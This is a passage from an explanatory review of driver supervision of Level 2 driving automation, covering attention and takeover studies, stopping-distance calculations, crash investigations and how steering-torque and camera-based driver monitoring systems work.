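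Interviews with Tesla owners fit this pattern. For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (2023), Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed people who used both Autopilot, Tesla's older system for steering and speed control, and an early test version of Full Self-Driving. Some had become complacent with Autopilot. They described working on a laptop, and one reported going 44 miles without looking up. The researchers found no such complacency with the test version of Full Self-Driving, which then made frequent mistakes on city streets. The software has improved a great deal since, so its users are probably somewhat less wary now.

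### Where drivers look

In *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, Gaspar and Carney (2019) used in-car cameras to record where ten people looked while commuting in a Tesla Model S on a busy interstate for a week. The drivers used Autopilot as much as they felt comfortable with. Over the whole week, they spent 74% of their glance time on the road ahead and 13% on the instrument panel. With Autopilot on, their longest single glances away from the road were longer, as was the longest total time they spent looking away within a cluster of glances. Gaspar and Carney concluded that automation may make drivers more willing to take an occasional very long look away, which would not show up in an average.

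In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) compared drivers' glances before and after 290 occasions when a driver switched Autopilot off on a highway in a non-critical situation. This is a good comparison because the driver, the car and the road are the same, and the two conditions are only a few seconds apart.

With Autopilot on, drivers looked away from the road for longer, and less often for driving-related reasons. Their most frequent and longest glances were down or to the centre of the dashboard and unrelated to driving. Of these, 22% lasted more than two seconds, compared with 4% in manual driving, according to Cars.com's *Tesla Drivers More Distracted With Autopilot Engaged, Study Finds*. The drivers did not compensate with longer looks at the road.

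Researchers often use two seconds as the threshold for a long glance because Klauer and colleagues found in 2006, using cameras in 100 ordinary cars, that looking away from the road for longer at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. At 70 mph, a car travels about 63 metres in that time. The finding applies to manual driving. A car that keeps its lane and its distance makes long glances less dangerous, except when the system itself causes the danger.

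Part of the change is immediate. *Visual attention and steering wheel control* (2021), a companion paper by Morando's group on 16 Tesla owners, found that drivers glanced down and at the centre of the dashboard more as soon as they switched Autopilot on, and that hands-free driving increased by 32%. Declining vigilance cannot explain a change that takes seconds. Complacency or habit is a better explanation, because these owners already knew the system.

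### Does it get worse with use?

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund, has worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to follow people who are new to the technology. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel. The researchers counted a driver as disengaged for handling a phone or other electronics, or for taking both hands off the wheel.

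Pilot Assist made little or no difference to drivers' engagement at first, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. After a month, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement when using it as they had been at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually, Reagan says in The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement* (2020). That ratio is high partly because drivers rarely take both hands off the wheel when they are steering themselves.

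A larger analysis, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), had less clear-cut results. It added 19 drivers to the original ten and divided the 29 into three groups, because Volvo's dealers had updated the software twice during the trial. (The journal version appeared in 2025 as *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*.) The next table shows the share of motorway time that drivers spent on visual-manual activities, meaning anything that occupies both eyes and hands, such as using a phone or touchscreen, eating or grooming.

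| Group | Manual driving, weeks 1–2 | Manual driving, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Total hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 2.6 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 3.0 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 25.9 |

Groups A and B were cautious at first. In the first fortnight they did less besides driving when they used Pilot Assist than when they didn't, but in the second fortnight they did more. Group C did other things for about a third of its Pilot Assist time from the beginning, and its later increase was not statistically significant.

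The growth in groups A and B is based on very little driving. Group B used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes of motorway driving in the second fortnight, so its 24.7% represents about nine minutes of activity among ten people. Most of the data come from group C. Drivers in that group covered more motorway miles and had the latest software, which kept steering in places where the original version stopped. Their training also emphasised the system's benefits, whereas groups A and B heard more about its limits. Reagan and colleagues could not separate these influences.

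Phone use also varied between groups. Group A handled phones during 1.3% of its Pilot Assist time in the first fortnight and 6.3% in the second. The figure fell from 0.6% to zero in group B and from 0.8% to 0.4% in group C. Massachusetts, where the trial took place, was debating a ban on handheld phones, which may have made the later groups more careful. Drivers in group B ate and groomed themselves instead of using phones. By the second fortnight, group A had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of its Pilot Assist time, while group B never did.

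Adaptive cruise control, which leaves the steering to the driver, changed behaviour less, and in inconsistent directions. This suggests that having to steer keeps people involved. *Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use* (Carsten, Perrier and Jamson, 2023), a review for the British transport department, similarly found that Level 2 systems increase inattention even when drivers keep their hands on the wheel, and that hands-free driving makes it worse. It also noted that few studies compare the two kinds of system directly, and that British drivers may behave better than the mostly North American drivers in the research.

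Drivers developed both good and bad habits over a month with Autopilot. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people new to partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3. When the car detected no hands on the wheel, it displayed a reminder, then escalated to sounds if the driver did not respond. The researchers examined 3,858 such alerts over 12,161 miles on Autopilot, along with the ten seconds before and after each one.

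Around the mildest alerts, drivers spent 9 percentage points more time looking off the road in week four than in week one, 9 points more on activities unrelated to driving, and 33 points more with no hands on the wheel. The rate of mild alerts rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated alerts fell by 64%. Mueller and colleagues infer that drivers learned how long they could do something else before the alerts escalated. That is closer to misuse than to complacency, because a driver who times the alerts knows what the car requires.

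The trial covers only the seconds around alerts, so it cannot show how drivers spent the rest of each trip. Drivers also varied widely. The car slowed down and locked a driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the journey 16 times, and 12 of those lockouts involved the same person.

None of these trials followed new users for longer than four weeks, so they don't show whether inattention keeps growing over months or years. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that the driver in a serious Autopilot accident is almost always an experienced user who has become too used to the system. This is weak evidence unless we know what share of Autopilot miles experienced users drive, but his explanation matches the psychologists'. The NTSB also found over-reliance in the San Antonio BlueCruise crash, where the driver kept looking at the infotainment screen. In the Philadelphia crash, it named over-reliance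 and phone use as likely causes of the driver's disengagement, with drink or drugs and speeding as further factors.

### The MIT study of functional vigilance

One large study found evidence to the contrary. *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by Fridman and colleagues at MIT, examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements in cars that had travelled 323,384 miles, 34.8% of them on Autopilot. Annotators identified about 8,700 "tricky situations", which could in theory have led to a crash, and judged whether the driver had anticipated the problem or responded in time.

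Drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6% of cases and reacted promptly in another 4.5%, according to Rei, in *MIT Study*, a summary on the technology site Slashdot. The remaining 4.9% fell under "other", and the annotators recorded no slow or missed responses. Fridman and colleagues concluded that trust in Autopilot had not seriously degraded these drivers' "functional vigilance", meaning their ability to detect critical signals and to judge when and where to let the car drive.

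In The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, Edward Niedermeyer criticizes the study's sample. Some participants were Tesla owners recruited partly through online forums, where enthusiasts and shareholders gather. Others borrowed MIT's cars after the researchers had checked their criminal and driving records and given them more training than a buyer would normally get. All of them knew cameras were recording them. Niedermeyer is a long-standing critic of Tesla and discloses a quarrel with Fridman, but his objection doesn't depend on either.

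The IIHS trials also used volunteers, cameras and training. The cameras make the result stronger, because drivers who knew that a researcher would watch the video had good reason to behave well, and many of them still picked up a phone or food.

A more serious weakness is that the study sampled disengagements. If the car drifts towards the next lane and recovers by itself without the driver noticing, the driver doesn't disengage Autopilot and the event is missing from the data. A problem that the driver missed completely would appear only if it led to a crash or a very late rescue. The study found no late rescues, which is mildly reassuring. It also found no crashes, but this isn't reassuring because the cars drove only about 112,500 miles on Autopilot. Americans have roughly one police-reported crash per half a million miles, so even inattentive drivers could easily have covered that distance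 without one.

Drivers also averaged one tricky situation for every 13 miles on Autopilot. Fridman and colleagues suggest that the system's imperfections may have kept drivers alert, so the finding may not apply to a car that drives for weeks without needing help.

The MIT result and the glance studies can both be true. Drivers tend to look away when the road seems clear and look back as they approach a merge or a bend that has caused trouble before. This works well for problems they can anticipate, which made up nine-tenths of the MIT cases. It offers no protection when a car swerves on an empty road or sets off at a red light.

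Other studies also show drivers taking supervision seriously. In the online questionnaire for *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, owners said that they monitored the car's performance most of the time and seldom texted or watched videos. People tend to overstate their good behavior in questionnaires, but the paper also cites an on-road study by Stapel and colleagues that found no substantial difference in attention between manual and partially automated driving.

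Drivers seem to watch the road less when they are allowed to look away. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 41% of drivers' gaze was on the road during automated driving that needed no supervision, compared with 75% when they drove themselves. Mueller's Autopilot users looked at the road or mirrors 74% of the time around alerts. The studies measured gaze differently, but most Level 2 drivers evidently keep supervising, with lapses.

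### Less work, more fatigue?

Carmakers sell these systems as a way to make long drives less tiring, and a fresher driver might supervise better, but whether this works depends on the kind of fatigue. Psychologists distinguish active fatigue, which comes from sustained effort, from passive fatigue, which comes from having too little to do. Automation can plausibly relieve the active fatigue of hours in stop-and-go traffic by taking over the pedals. On a straight, empty motorway, drivers develop passive fatigue instead, and automation leaves them even less to do.

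Pilots complained of passive fatigue long before drivers did. NASA researchers found that cockpit automation became harder for pilots to monitor as it became more dependable. The NASA psychologist Stephen Casner says in Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot’s Limits* that watching a system that is doing well is "very tiring". IIHS's *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* (2020) reports similar signs in drivers. As automation becomes more reliable, they blink longer and more often, and their minds wander more.

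The evidence from real roads is mixed. Reagan and colleagues describe two studies in which McDonnell and colleagues measured the workload of people new to partial automation. On the first drives, the system made no clear difference to workload. After six weeks of practice, their workload was higher with the system on than when they drove manually. Their workload with the system on had fallen since the first drives, but only on the simpler interstate. Supervising the system can therefore take effort, at least for people who do it properly.

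Some drivers relieve boredom with a second task. A podcast or a conversation may keep them awake without distracting them much. Texting also keeps them awake, but it takes their eyes off the road. Reagan and colleagues suggest that, other things being equal, a distracted driver should be safer with automated steering and speed control than without. They add that nobody has demonstrated this, and that drivers may lose the benefit by becoming distracted more often.

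### How attentive a driver the argument can assume

Drivers are attentive most of the time, but supervision requires more than that because the system can fail without warning at any moment. In the Volvo trial, drivers with Pilot Assist spent between 6% and 34% of the time on activities that occupied their eyes and hands, depending on the group and the fortnight. If the system had failed silently at a random moment, the chance that a driver in group C was occupied would have been about one in three. This figure overstates the danger in one respect, because drivers did not look away from the road for the whole of each activity.

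Glance studies understate the danger in one respect, because cameras record where a driver's eyes point but not what the driver has taken in. Carsten and colleagues describe how a demanding phone call or a wandering mind narrows a driver's gaze to a spot straight ahead. Such a driver scores well in a glance study but may not notice a car braking in the next lane.

Telling drivers to concentrate will not solve the problem, which IIHS notes persists even among people who understand the system's limits and have resolved to stay focused. IIHS recommends that cars share the steering with the driver, so that small corrections by hand do not switch the system off, and that they leave decisions such as lane changes to the driver. People attend to what they control, so this addresses the cause of complacency. The industry has mostly moved toward hands-free driving and automatic lane changes instead.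 Drivers can therefore be relied on to supervise only as far as the car itself keeps them attentive, and they are least reliable with the systems that work best.

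## Whether an attentive driver can step in soon enough

Even if a car kept its driver's eyes on the road for the whole journey, the driver would still have to recognise each failure and correct it before the car hit anything. Whether drivers can do this depends partly on speed, because a fast car needs a long distance to stop, and partly on what they expect the car to do.

### The steps of a takeover

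Imagine a motorway driver whose car is approaching a van that has broken down in the lane. To avoid a collision, the driver has to:

1. see the van
2. realise that the car is not going to respond to it
3. choose between braking and steering
4. move a foot to the pedal or a hand to the wheel, and act
5. stabilise the car, without skidding or straying into another lane.

The second step, judging whether the car will brake, does not arise in ordinary driving. Manual drivers know the car won't brake unless they do, but a supervising driver expects it to brake, as it has for hundreds of other vehicles. A driver who always braked first would get little use out of the system, so most drivers wait, at least briefly. The only sign of failure is that the car doesn't brake, and the driver can't be sure of that until the car has passed the point where it normally would.

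A takeover request removes this step. A driver looking up from a book may take longer to find the van, but knows they must deal with it. After a silent failure, the driver has to work that out without being told, while the car keeps approaching the van.

### How much time the road allows

A car at speed v covers a distance vt in the t seconds before the driver brakes, and then v²/2a while it brakes to a stop at a constant deceleration a. The total stopping distance is

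d = vt + v²/2a.

For a car braking hard from 75 mph (33.5 m/s) on a dry road, at 7 m/s², the second term is about 80 metres. If the van comes into view 150 metres ahead, that leaves 70 metres, which the car covers in 2.1 seconds. The first four steps have to fit into that time. The table gives the time for other speeds and sight distances.

| Speed | Braking distance | Hazard visible at 50 m | at 100 m | at 150 m | at 200 m |
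|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 13 m | 2.8 s | 6.5 s | 10.2 s | 14.0 s |
| 45 mph | 29 m | 1.0 s | 3.5 s | 6.0 s | 8.5 s |
| 60 mph | 51 m | none | 1.8 s | 3.7 s | 5.5 s |
| 75 mph | 80 m | none | 0.6 s | 2.1 s | 3.6 s |

On a wet road, the car might slow at only 4 m/s². Braking from 75 mph then takes about 140 metres, which leaves the driver 0.3 seconds before they must brake, instead of 2.1. On the dry road, a driver who brakes one second too late at 75 mph hits the van at about 48 mph.

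Drivers of ordinary cars take roughly 1.5 seconds to brake for a complete surprise, according to a 2000 review by Marc Green. That leaves a supervising driver about 0.6 seconds to realise that the car won't respond. If the van is visible only from 100 metres, as a dark vehicle might be at night, neither a supervising driver nor a manual one can stop in time from 75 mph. The manual driver's only advantage is that they may have chosen a lower speed.

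Steering can require less room than braking. Moving three metres sideways with a lateral acceleration of 4 m/s² takes about 1.7 seconds, or 58 metres at 75 mph, which leaves the driver 2.7 seconds to react instead of 2.1. But the driver has to know that the next lane is empty.

These figures assume that the driver starts to react as soon as the van appears. A driver who waits for the car has a different deadline. If the car normally brakes at c, it should start at a distance of v²/2c from the van, while the driver can leave hard braking until v²/2a. The time between those two points is

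(v/2)(1/c − 1/a).

At 75 mph, a car that normally slows at 3 m/s² should start braking 187 metres from the van. If the driver notices at that point that it hasn't, 3.2 seconds are left to step in. If the car usually brakes later and harder, at 5 m/s², the driver has only one second. At 30 mph, the driver has 1.3 seconds even if the car normally slows at 3 m/s². A clear view is therefore of limited help to a driver who waits for the car to act. Cars that brake early are easier to supervise because they leave the driver more time.

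### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

In 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo Cars published three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, all Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving. Each spent half an hour on a rural track in Sweden in a car that drove itself almost faultlessly behind another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. The vehicle in front then swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag, about three seconds before the test car reached it. Participants could also have seen the obstacle in a bend 14 seconds beforehand. At 70 km/h, a driver three seconds from an obstacle has about 1.6 seconds to start braking hard.

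In the first experiment, 30 drivers received brief instructions to supervise and no reminders to look at the road. Eleven looked away for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the car reached the obstacle. The car braked by itself, so nobody crashed. Only one driver had started steering before the car braked.

In the other two experiments, the car did not react to the obstacle. In one, 16 drivers first read a two-page manual about the system's limits, and the car reminded them to look ahead if they looked away for too long. Five of them hit the bag. In the other, 60 drivers had half an hour of training, which covered the car's failure to detect objects on the road, and half of them also had to keep their hands on the wheel. Sixteen of the 60 crashed. Altogether, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle.

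The reminders did keep drivers' eyes on the road. All five drivers who hit the bag after reading the manual were looking straight ahead for the last five seconds before they hit it. Having to hold the wheel made no significant difference to how many drivers crashed (9 of 30 who had to hold it, against 7 of 30 who didn't).

Victor and colleagues therefore attribute the crashes more to what drivers expected than to where they were looking. The drivers saw the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it. One driver, who realised too late that it wouldn't, recalled thinking at first that "it might handle this". On a scale of 1 to 7, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, while those who didn't crash rated it at 3.8.

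An earlier event in the experiment with the manual supports this explanation. After 15 minutes, the car drifted slowly into the next lane and stayed there for 8 to 18 seconds unless the driver steered back. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing, although they had plenty of time. Five of the 16 still hit the bag 15 minutes later, despite having experienced this failure.

Where drivers looked still mattered somewhat. In the experiment with training, about six of the 16 drivers who crashed glanced away from the road during the last five seconds, compared with about three of the 44 who didn't crash. The trust ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because drivers gave them after the event and may have been explaining why they hadn't acted.

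The rate on public roads could be higher or lower than 28%. The track had no other traffic, experimenters sat in the car, and some participants thought that hitting the target would probably not be dangerous. Two of the five who hit the bag after reading the manual said they had decided not to intervene. But the participants had just received explicit instructions to supervise, and had only half an hour to become complacent, whereas owners have months. The experiments had no comparison group driving manually, so they can't show how many people would have hit the obstacle without the automation.

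### What a takeover request changes

Pipkorn's thesis, *The automation effect* (2020), reports two test-track experiments. In the first, drivers supervised a car that did not warn them about an obstacle, and a third of them responded late or not at all and crashed. This experiment had a similar set-up to Victor's and came from the same research project, so it is not independent confirmation of Victor's results. In the second, drivers could stop supervising, and the car issued a takeover request shortly before the hazard came into view. Every driver resumed control and none crashed, whether the automation had been on for a short or a long time. They responded much as they did when they had driven manually throughout.

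The request alerted drivers that they had to act, and it came before they could see the hazard. Pipkorn thinks this timing is probably why they did better than drivers in earlier simulator studies. The results do not show that people drive better after ignoring the road. A car cannot give such a warning of a silent failure.

Most research on reaction times also concerns requested takeovers. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, in which the average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds. In these studies, drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request was a sound or a vibration. They were slower when holding a device or doing a visual task. Age had no consistent effect.

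Drivers take their time when they can, so some of the delay in measured takeover times is due to a lack of hurry rather than a lack of ability. In an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton without any emergency, takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The average driver would therefore not necessarily crash, even though the 2.7 seconds is longer than the 2.1 seconds available for the van.

Takeover times look too reassuring for two other reasons. The meta-analysis combined averages, and Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers could have been much slower, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. They also note that the analysis measured how soon people took over, but not how well they then drove.

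A more fundamental problem is that takeover time is usually measured from the car's request to take over. A silent failure comes with no request, and a driver who never notices the failure has no takeover time. If researchers averaged the times of the drivers who steered around the garbage bag in Victor's study, they would leave out those who drove into it.

### Silent failures in the simulator

In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) put 48 drivers through six silent failures each in a simulator. In each failure, the car gave no warning of a hazard and drove on. In one, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked vehicle, and in another, a parked car pulled out into the lane. Drivers failed to take over in 32 of the 218 events analysed, or about 15%.

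On average, drivers acted 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. This margin was about a second longer when the hazard was visible from the start than when it was hidden at first, and about 0.6 seconds longer by day than at night. Drivers also failed to take over more often at night and when the hazard was hidden.

For a stationary obstacle, the driver must start braking at least v/2a seconds before the car would otherwise hit it, where v is the car's speed and a is its deceleration. At 7 m/s², this is 1.0 second at 30 mph and 1.4 seconds at 45 mph. A takeover 1.1 seconds before impact would just about prevent a crash at 30 mph, but not at 45 mph. The simulator paused as soon as a driver pressed the brake beyond a tenth of its travel or turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees, and the researchers counted this as a success. The remaining 85% of events therefore include every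 reaction that passed either threshold, whether or not it would have prevented the collision.

The participants also had reason to expect failures, because they practised on one silent failure before the test and then encountered six more in a single drive. An owner whose car last made a serious mistake months ago would be less prepared.

Some of the drivers had a display that could help with the second step. It drew boxes on the windscreen around the objects that the car had detected, so a pedestrian without a box was one that the car had missed. The driver compares the boxes with the road, so this display doesn't need an algorithm to detect anomalies, unlike the one that Shleibik and colleagues proposed. Drivers with the boxes rated their awareness of the situation higher than drivers without a display, and drivers with higher ratings took over more often. But they gave these ratings after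 each event, when they knew how it had ended. Wang and colleagues found no significant direct effect of the display on successful takeovers.

Keeping the driver's hands involved in the steering can also help. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) had 24 drivers overtake slower traffic on a simulated two-lane road at 50 km/h. In each of eight automated drives, the car steered towards a motorcyclist it had failed to detect. In four of them, the driver and the car both applied force to the steering wheel throughout. In the other four, the car steered alone until the driver pushed hard enough to take over completely.

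When drivers shared the steering with the car, they reacted sooner, by 1.3 standard deviations, and stayed further from a collision. This is consistent with IIHS's recommendation that cars share the steering with the driver. The comparison is not entirely fair, because George and colleagues defined a reaction differently in the two modes. They had also warned the drivers that the car might cause a collision, and the drivers controlled only the steering. Across the drives, reactions were slower when drivers felt more in control, so that feeling may be a poor guide to how quickly they would catch a mistake.

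Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, found that simulator drivers made longer and more variable manoeuvres for a pedestrian than for a stationary crash scene. One plausible reason is that a pedestrian may keep walking, stop or turn back, which makes it harder to choose between braking and steering. A conversation or a memory task affected how drivers controlled the car less than the type of hazard did. Texting could still do more harm than either task, because it requires drivers to look away from the road.

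### Takeovers on real roads

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, November 2026) covers the largest recent set of real takeovers, 16,446 from 364 drivers and 99 car models. The carmaker's own system was driving in about two-thirds of them, and openpilot, which owners install themselves, was driving in the rest. Removing turns, lane changes, stops at red lights and unclear cases left 6,206 takeovers during ordinary lane keeping or following.

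In 2,031 of these, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. Wang and Zhou measured the danger by time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of the cases, time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. Where the driver braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. The typical conflict took about 2.1 seconds to resolve, and roughly a quarter lasted more than five seconds.

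The time to collision can keep falling even when a driver brakes early and hard enough to avoid a crash. Suppose that the gap is 40 metres, the closing speed is 10 m/s and the vehicle ahead keeps a constant speed. The time to collision is then four seconds. Gentle, steady braking at 1.25 m/s² is just enough to avoid a crash, but the time to collision keeps falling unless the driver brakes at more than 2.5 m/s². (In general, the thresholds are c²/2s and c²/s, where c is the closing speed and s is the gap.) The figures still show that a takeover is not complete when the driver touches the pedal. Braking takes time to build up, so the stopping distances calculated earlier, which assume full braking from the start, are slightly too short.

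Wang and Zhou also found signs that drivers notice when the car brakes too little. They fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over, then applied it to the moments before. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing in faster, relative to the gap, than the model predicted for a human driver. So some drivers probably complete the second step before an emergency develops, although accounting for this difference only slightly improved predictions of when they would take over.

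### The failures that drivers catch

A defender of supervision could object that crash records contain only the failures that drivers missed. Every day, drivers brake for a car that the system has overlooked, and nobody files a report. Judging supervising drivers by crashes alone would then leave out the times they stepped in soon enough.

Real-world data support this objection. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 takeovers that involved a thin safety margin, harsh braking or other unusual motion. In 323 of them, the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle in its path. In 97 of those, the vehicle was plainly visible on video but was missing, late or wrong in the car's recorded data. Many of these were probably silent failures that the driver caught, although the recordings don't identify the cause. The recordings also can't show what would have happened if the system had stayed on, and some of the cars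 might have braked in time.

But this dataset can't show how often drivers step in soon enough, because, like the MIT study of Autopilot, it leaves out failures to which the driver never reacted. If drivers caught 9,900 dangerous failures, the dataset would contain the same 9,900 clips whether they had missed 100 others or 3,000.

Drivers' successful interventions are a strong reason to keep the driver in a current Level 2 car, because at least some of them prevented crashes. But they don't show that the driver is a reliable backup. To show that, researchers would have to record all of the system's dangerous errors, including those that nobody noticed at the time.

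### When the driver's input causes the crash

Drivers can also act quickly but do the wrong thing. On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman standing in her front room. *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (Condon, 2026) reports that the driver had Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on and told police so.

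Data from the car show that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). The street had a 30 mph limit and ended at a junction where traffic had to turn right. The car went straight on and hit the house at more than 70 mph. The weather was clear, the road was dry and it was still light.

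The pedal data do not show why the driver's foot was on the accelerator. The driver might have pressed it by mistake while trying to brake, or might have wanted the car to go faster. The driver told police about passing out, and the driver's phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough", according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. By early July the driver faced a manslaughter charge, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026). The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it released its findings on 15 July, so it is too early to call this a mistaken takeover.

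In any takeover, the driver may press the wrong pedal. In Victor's first experiment, the driver who had fallen asleep pressed the accelerator when an experimenter asked them to press the brake. The test car had already stopped, so this did no harm.

The Texas crash also shows that a driver's override can prevent the system from doing what it otherwise would have. Level 2 cars allow this because they cannot easily tell whether the driver is correcting the system or making a mistake. Some carmakers cut the power if the driver floors the accelerator with an obstacle directly ahead, but usually only at low speed. This is harder to justify at higher speeds, because a driver may need full power to get out of danger.

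### Which failures a watching driver can correct

Whether an attentive driver can act in time depends on the kind of failure. If a car sets off while the light is still red, accelerating at 2 m/s² with crossing traffic five metres ahead, the driver can stop before reaching the traffic by braking hard within about two seconds of the car starting to move. The error is obvious to anyone looking at the light, so an attentive driver should usually stop in time.

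Even a perfectly attentive driver may not prevent a crash after the kind of sudden swerve that Tesla warns about. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres of room on each side. If it accelerates sideways at 2 m/s², it reaches the line in just under a second. Having hands on the wheel saves some time, but a surprised driver would still often be too late.

Many failures fall between these two cases. The driver has several seconds, as in Victor's drift into the next lane, but may spend them expecting the car to correct itself. The assumption that the driver will act in time therefore holds for many failures but not all, and nobody knows the proportions on public roads. Carmakers can improve the odds without changing how drivers behave, for example by limiting the car's speed. If a van is visible from 150 metres away, the driver has 2.1 seconds to start braking at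 75 mph and 3.7 seconds at 60 mph.

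## How a car checks that the driver is attentive

Drivers' attention lapses, so most Level 2 cars have a driver monitoring system, which uses sensors and software to estimate whether the driver is attentive and issues an alert if not. A driver who is supervising properly has their hands on the wheel or free to take it, their eyes on the road and their mind on the driving. A driver can meet some of these conditions but not others, for example by holding the wheel while reading a message or looking straight ahead while planning dinner.

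| What the driver needs | Sensor | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel | Torque sensor in the steering column | Turning force on the wheel | A light or balanced grip |
| Hands on the wheel | Touch sensor in the rim | Contact with a hand | Whether the driver is steering |
| Eyes on the road | Camera facing the driver | Direction of the head and eyes | An object that blocks the driver's view |
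| Mind on the driving | None | Nothing directly | Daydreaming, or misplaced trust in the car |

### Sensing hands through the steering wheel

When a driver turns the wheel, a thin bar in the steering column twists slightly. Power steering already measures this twist to work out how much help to give, so a Level 2 system can use the same sensor at almost no extra cost. It works in four steps:

1. The sensor converts the twist into torque, which is the force on the rim multiplied by its distance from the centre of the wheel.
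2. Software allows for the torque that comes from the road and from the car's own steering motor.
3. If enough torque remains, the software assumes that a hand is on the wheel and restarts a timer.
4. If the timer runs out, the car issues an alert, then stronger ones.

In Ford's hands-required mode, the first alert is a message on the instrument panel after 15 seconds without steering input, according to the NTSB.

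Measuring torque on the steering wheel sometimes leads to unnecessary reminders for attentive drivers. A hand that rests on the right side of the wheel, 19 cm from the centre, with a weight of 5 newtons produces a clockwise torque of about 1 newton-metre. An equally heavy hand in the same position on the left cancels this torque. On a straight road, the car may therefore tell a driver with both hands correctly on the wheel to hold it. Some cars avoid this with a touch sensor, which detects the change in electrical capacitance when a hand touches the rim.

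The more serious problem is that a driver can hold the wheel without watching the road. On 23 March 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a crash barrier in Mountain View, California, and its driver died. The car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 34 of the last 60 seconds, though not for the final six. The NTSB found that the driver had been playing a game on a phone while Autopilot was on.

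Early systems also allowed very long gaps in detected steering torque. On a trip that ended in a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and detected torque from the driver for a total of 25 seconds. After these crashes, the NTSB pressed six carmakers that relied on torque alone to find a better way of checking on drivers. Ford was not among them because it did not yet make Level 2 cars, but it added a camera when it began making them.

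### From a camera image to an alert

Designs vary, but a typical camera system works like this:

1. An infrared lamp lights the driver's face, so that the camera also works at night.
2. Software finds the face in the image, then the corners of the eyes, the eyelids and the pupils.
3. The arrangement of these features shows which way the head is facing, and the position of the pupils shows which way the eyes have turned within it.
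4. The software combines the two into a line that runs from the eyes in the direction of the gaze.
5. It compares this line with a map of the cabin, divided into zones, and records the zone that the line passes through.
6. While the line passes through a zone that doesn't count as the road, a timer runs. It returns to zero when the driver looks back.
7. If the timer reaches its limit, the car issues an alert.

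Some drivers turn their heads when they look away from the road, while others move only their eyes. Engineers compare the first group to owls and the second to lizards. A system that tracks only the head doesn't detect when the second group looks away.

In the 2022 Mustang Mach-E, the zones include the windscreen, the instrument panel, the central touchscreen, the side windows and the footwells, and only looking through the windscreen counts as attentive. If the driver looks elsewhere for five seconds, the car gives a message and a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, the chime comes three seconds after the message. If the driver still doesn't look ahead, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration or similar physical signal, and finally brakes.

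The camera's estimate of the driver's gaze direction can be wrong by up to 4.1 degrees. At the bottom edge of the windscreen, about 91 cm from the driver's eyes, that is an error of up to 6.6 cm, which is small enough to distinguish looking at the road from looking at the touchscreen.

Ford's camera system does not check for drowsiness or drunkenness. A separate Ford feature infers drowsiness from variations in the driver's steering, so it does not work while BlueCruise is steering the car.

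### San Antonio: glances that reset the timer

At 9:48 pm on 24 February 2024, a Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane. The road was straight, dry and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds. A driver further ahead had seen the Honda in time to change lanes. Neither the Mach-E nor its driver braked or steered before the crash, which killed the Honda's driver.

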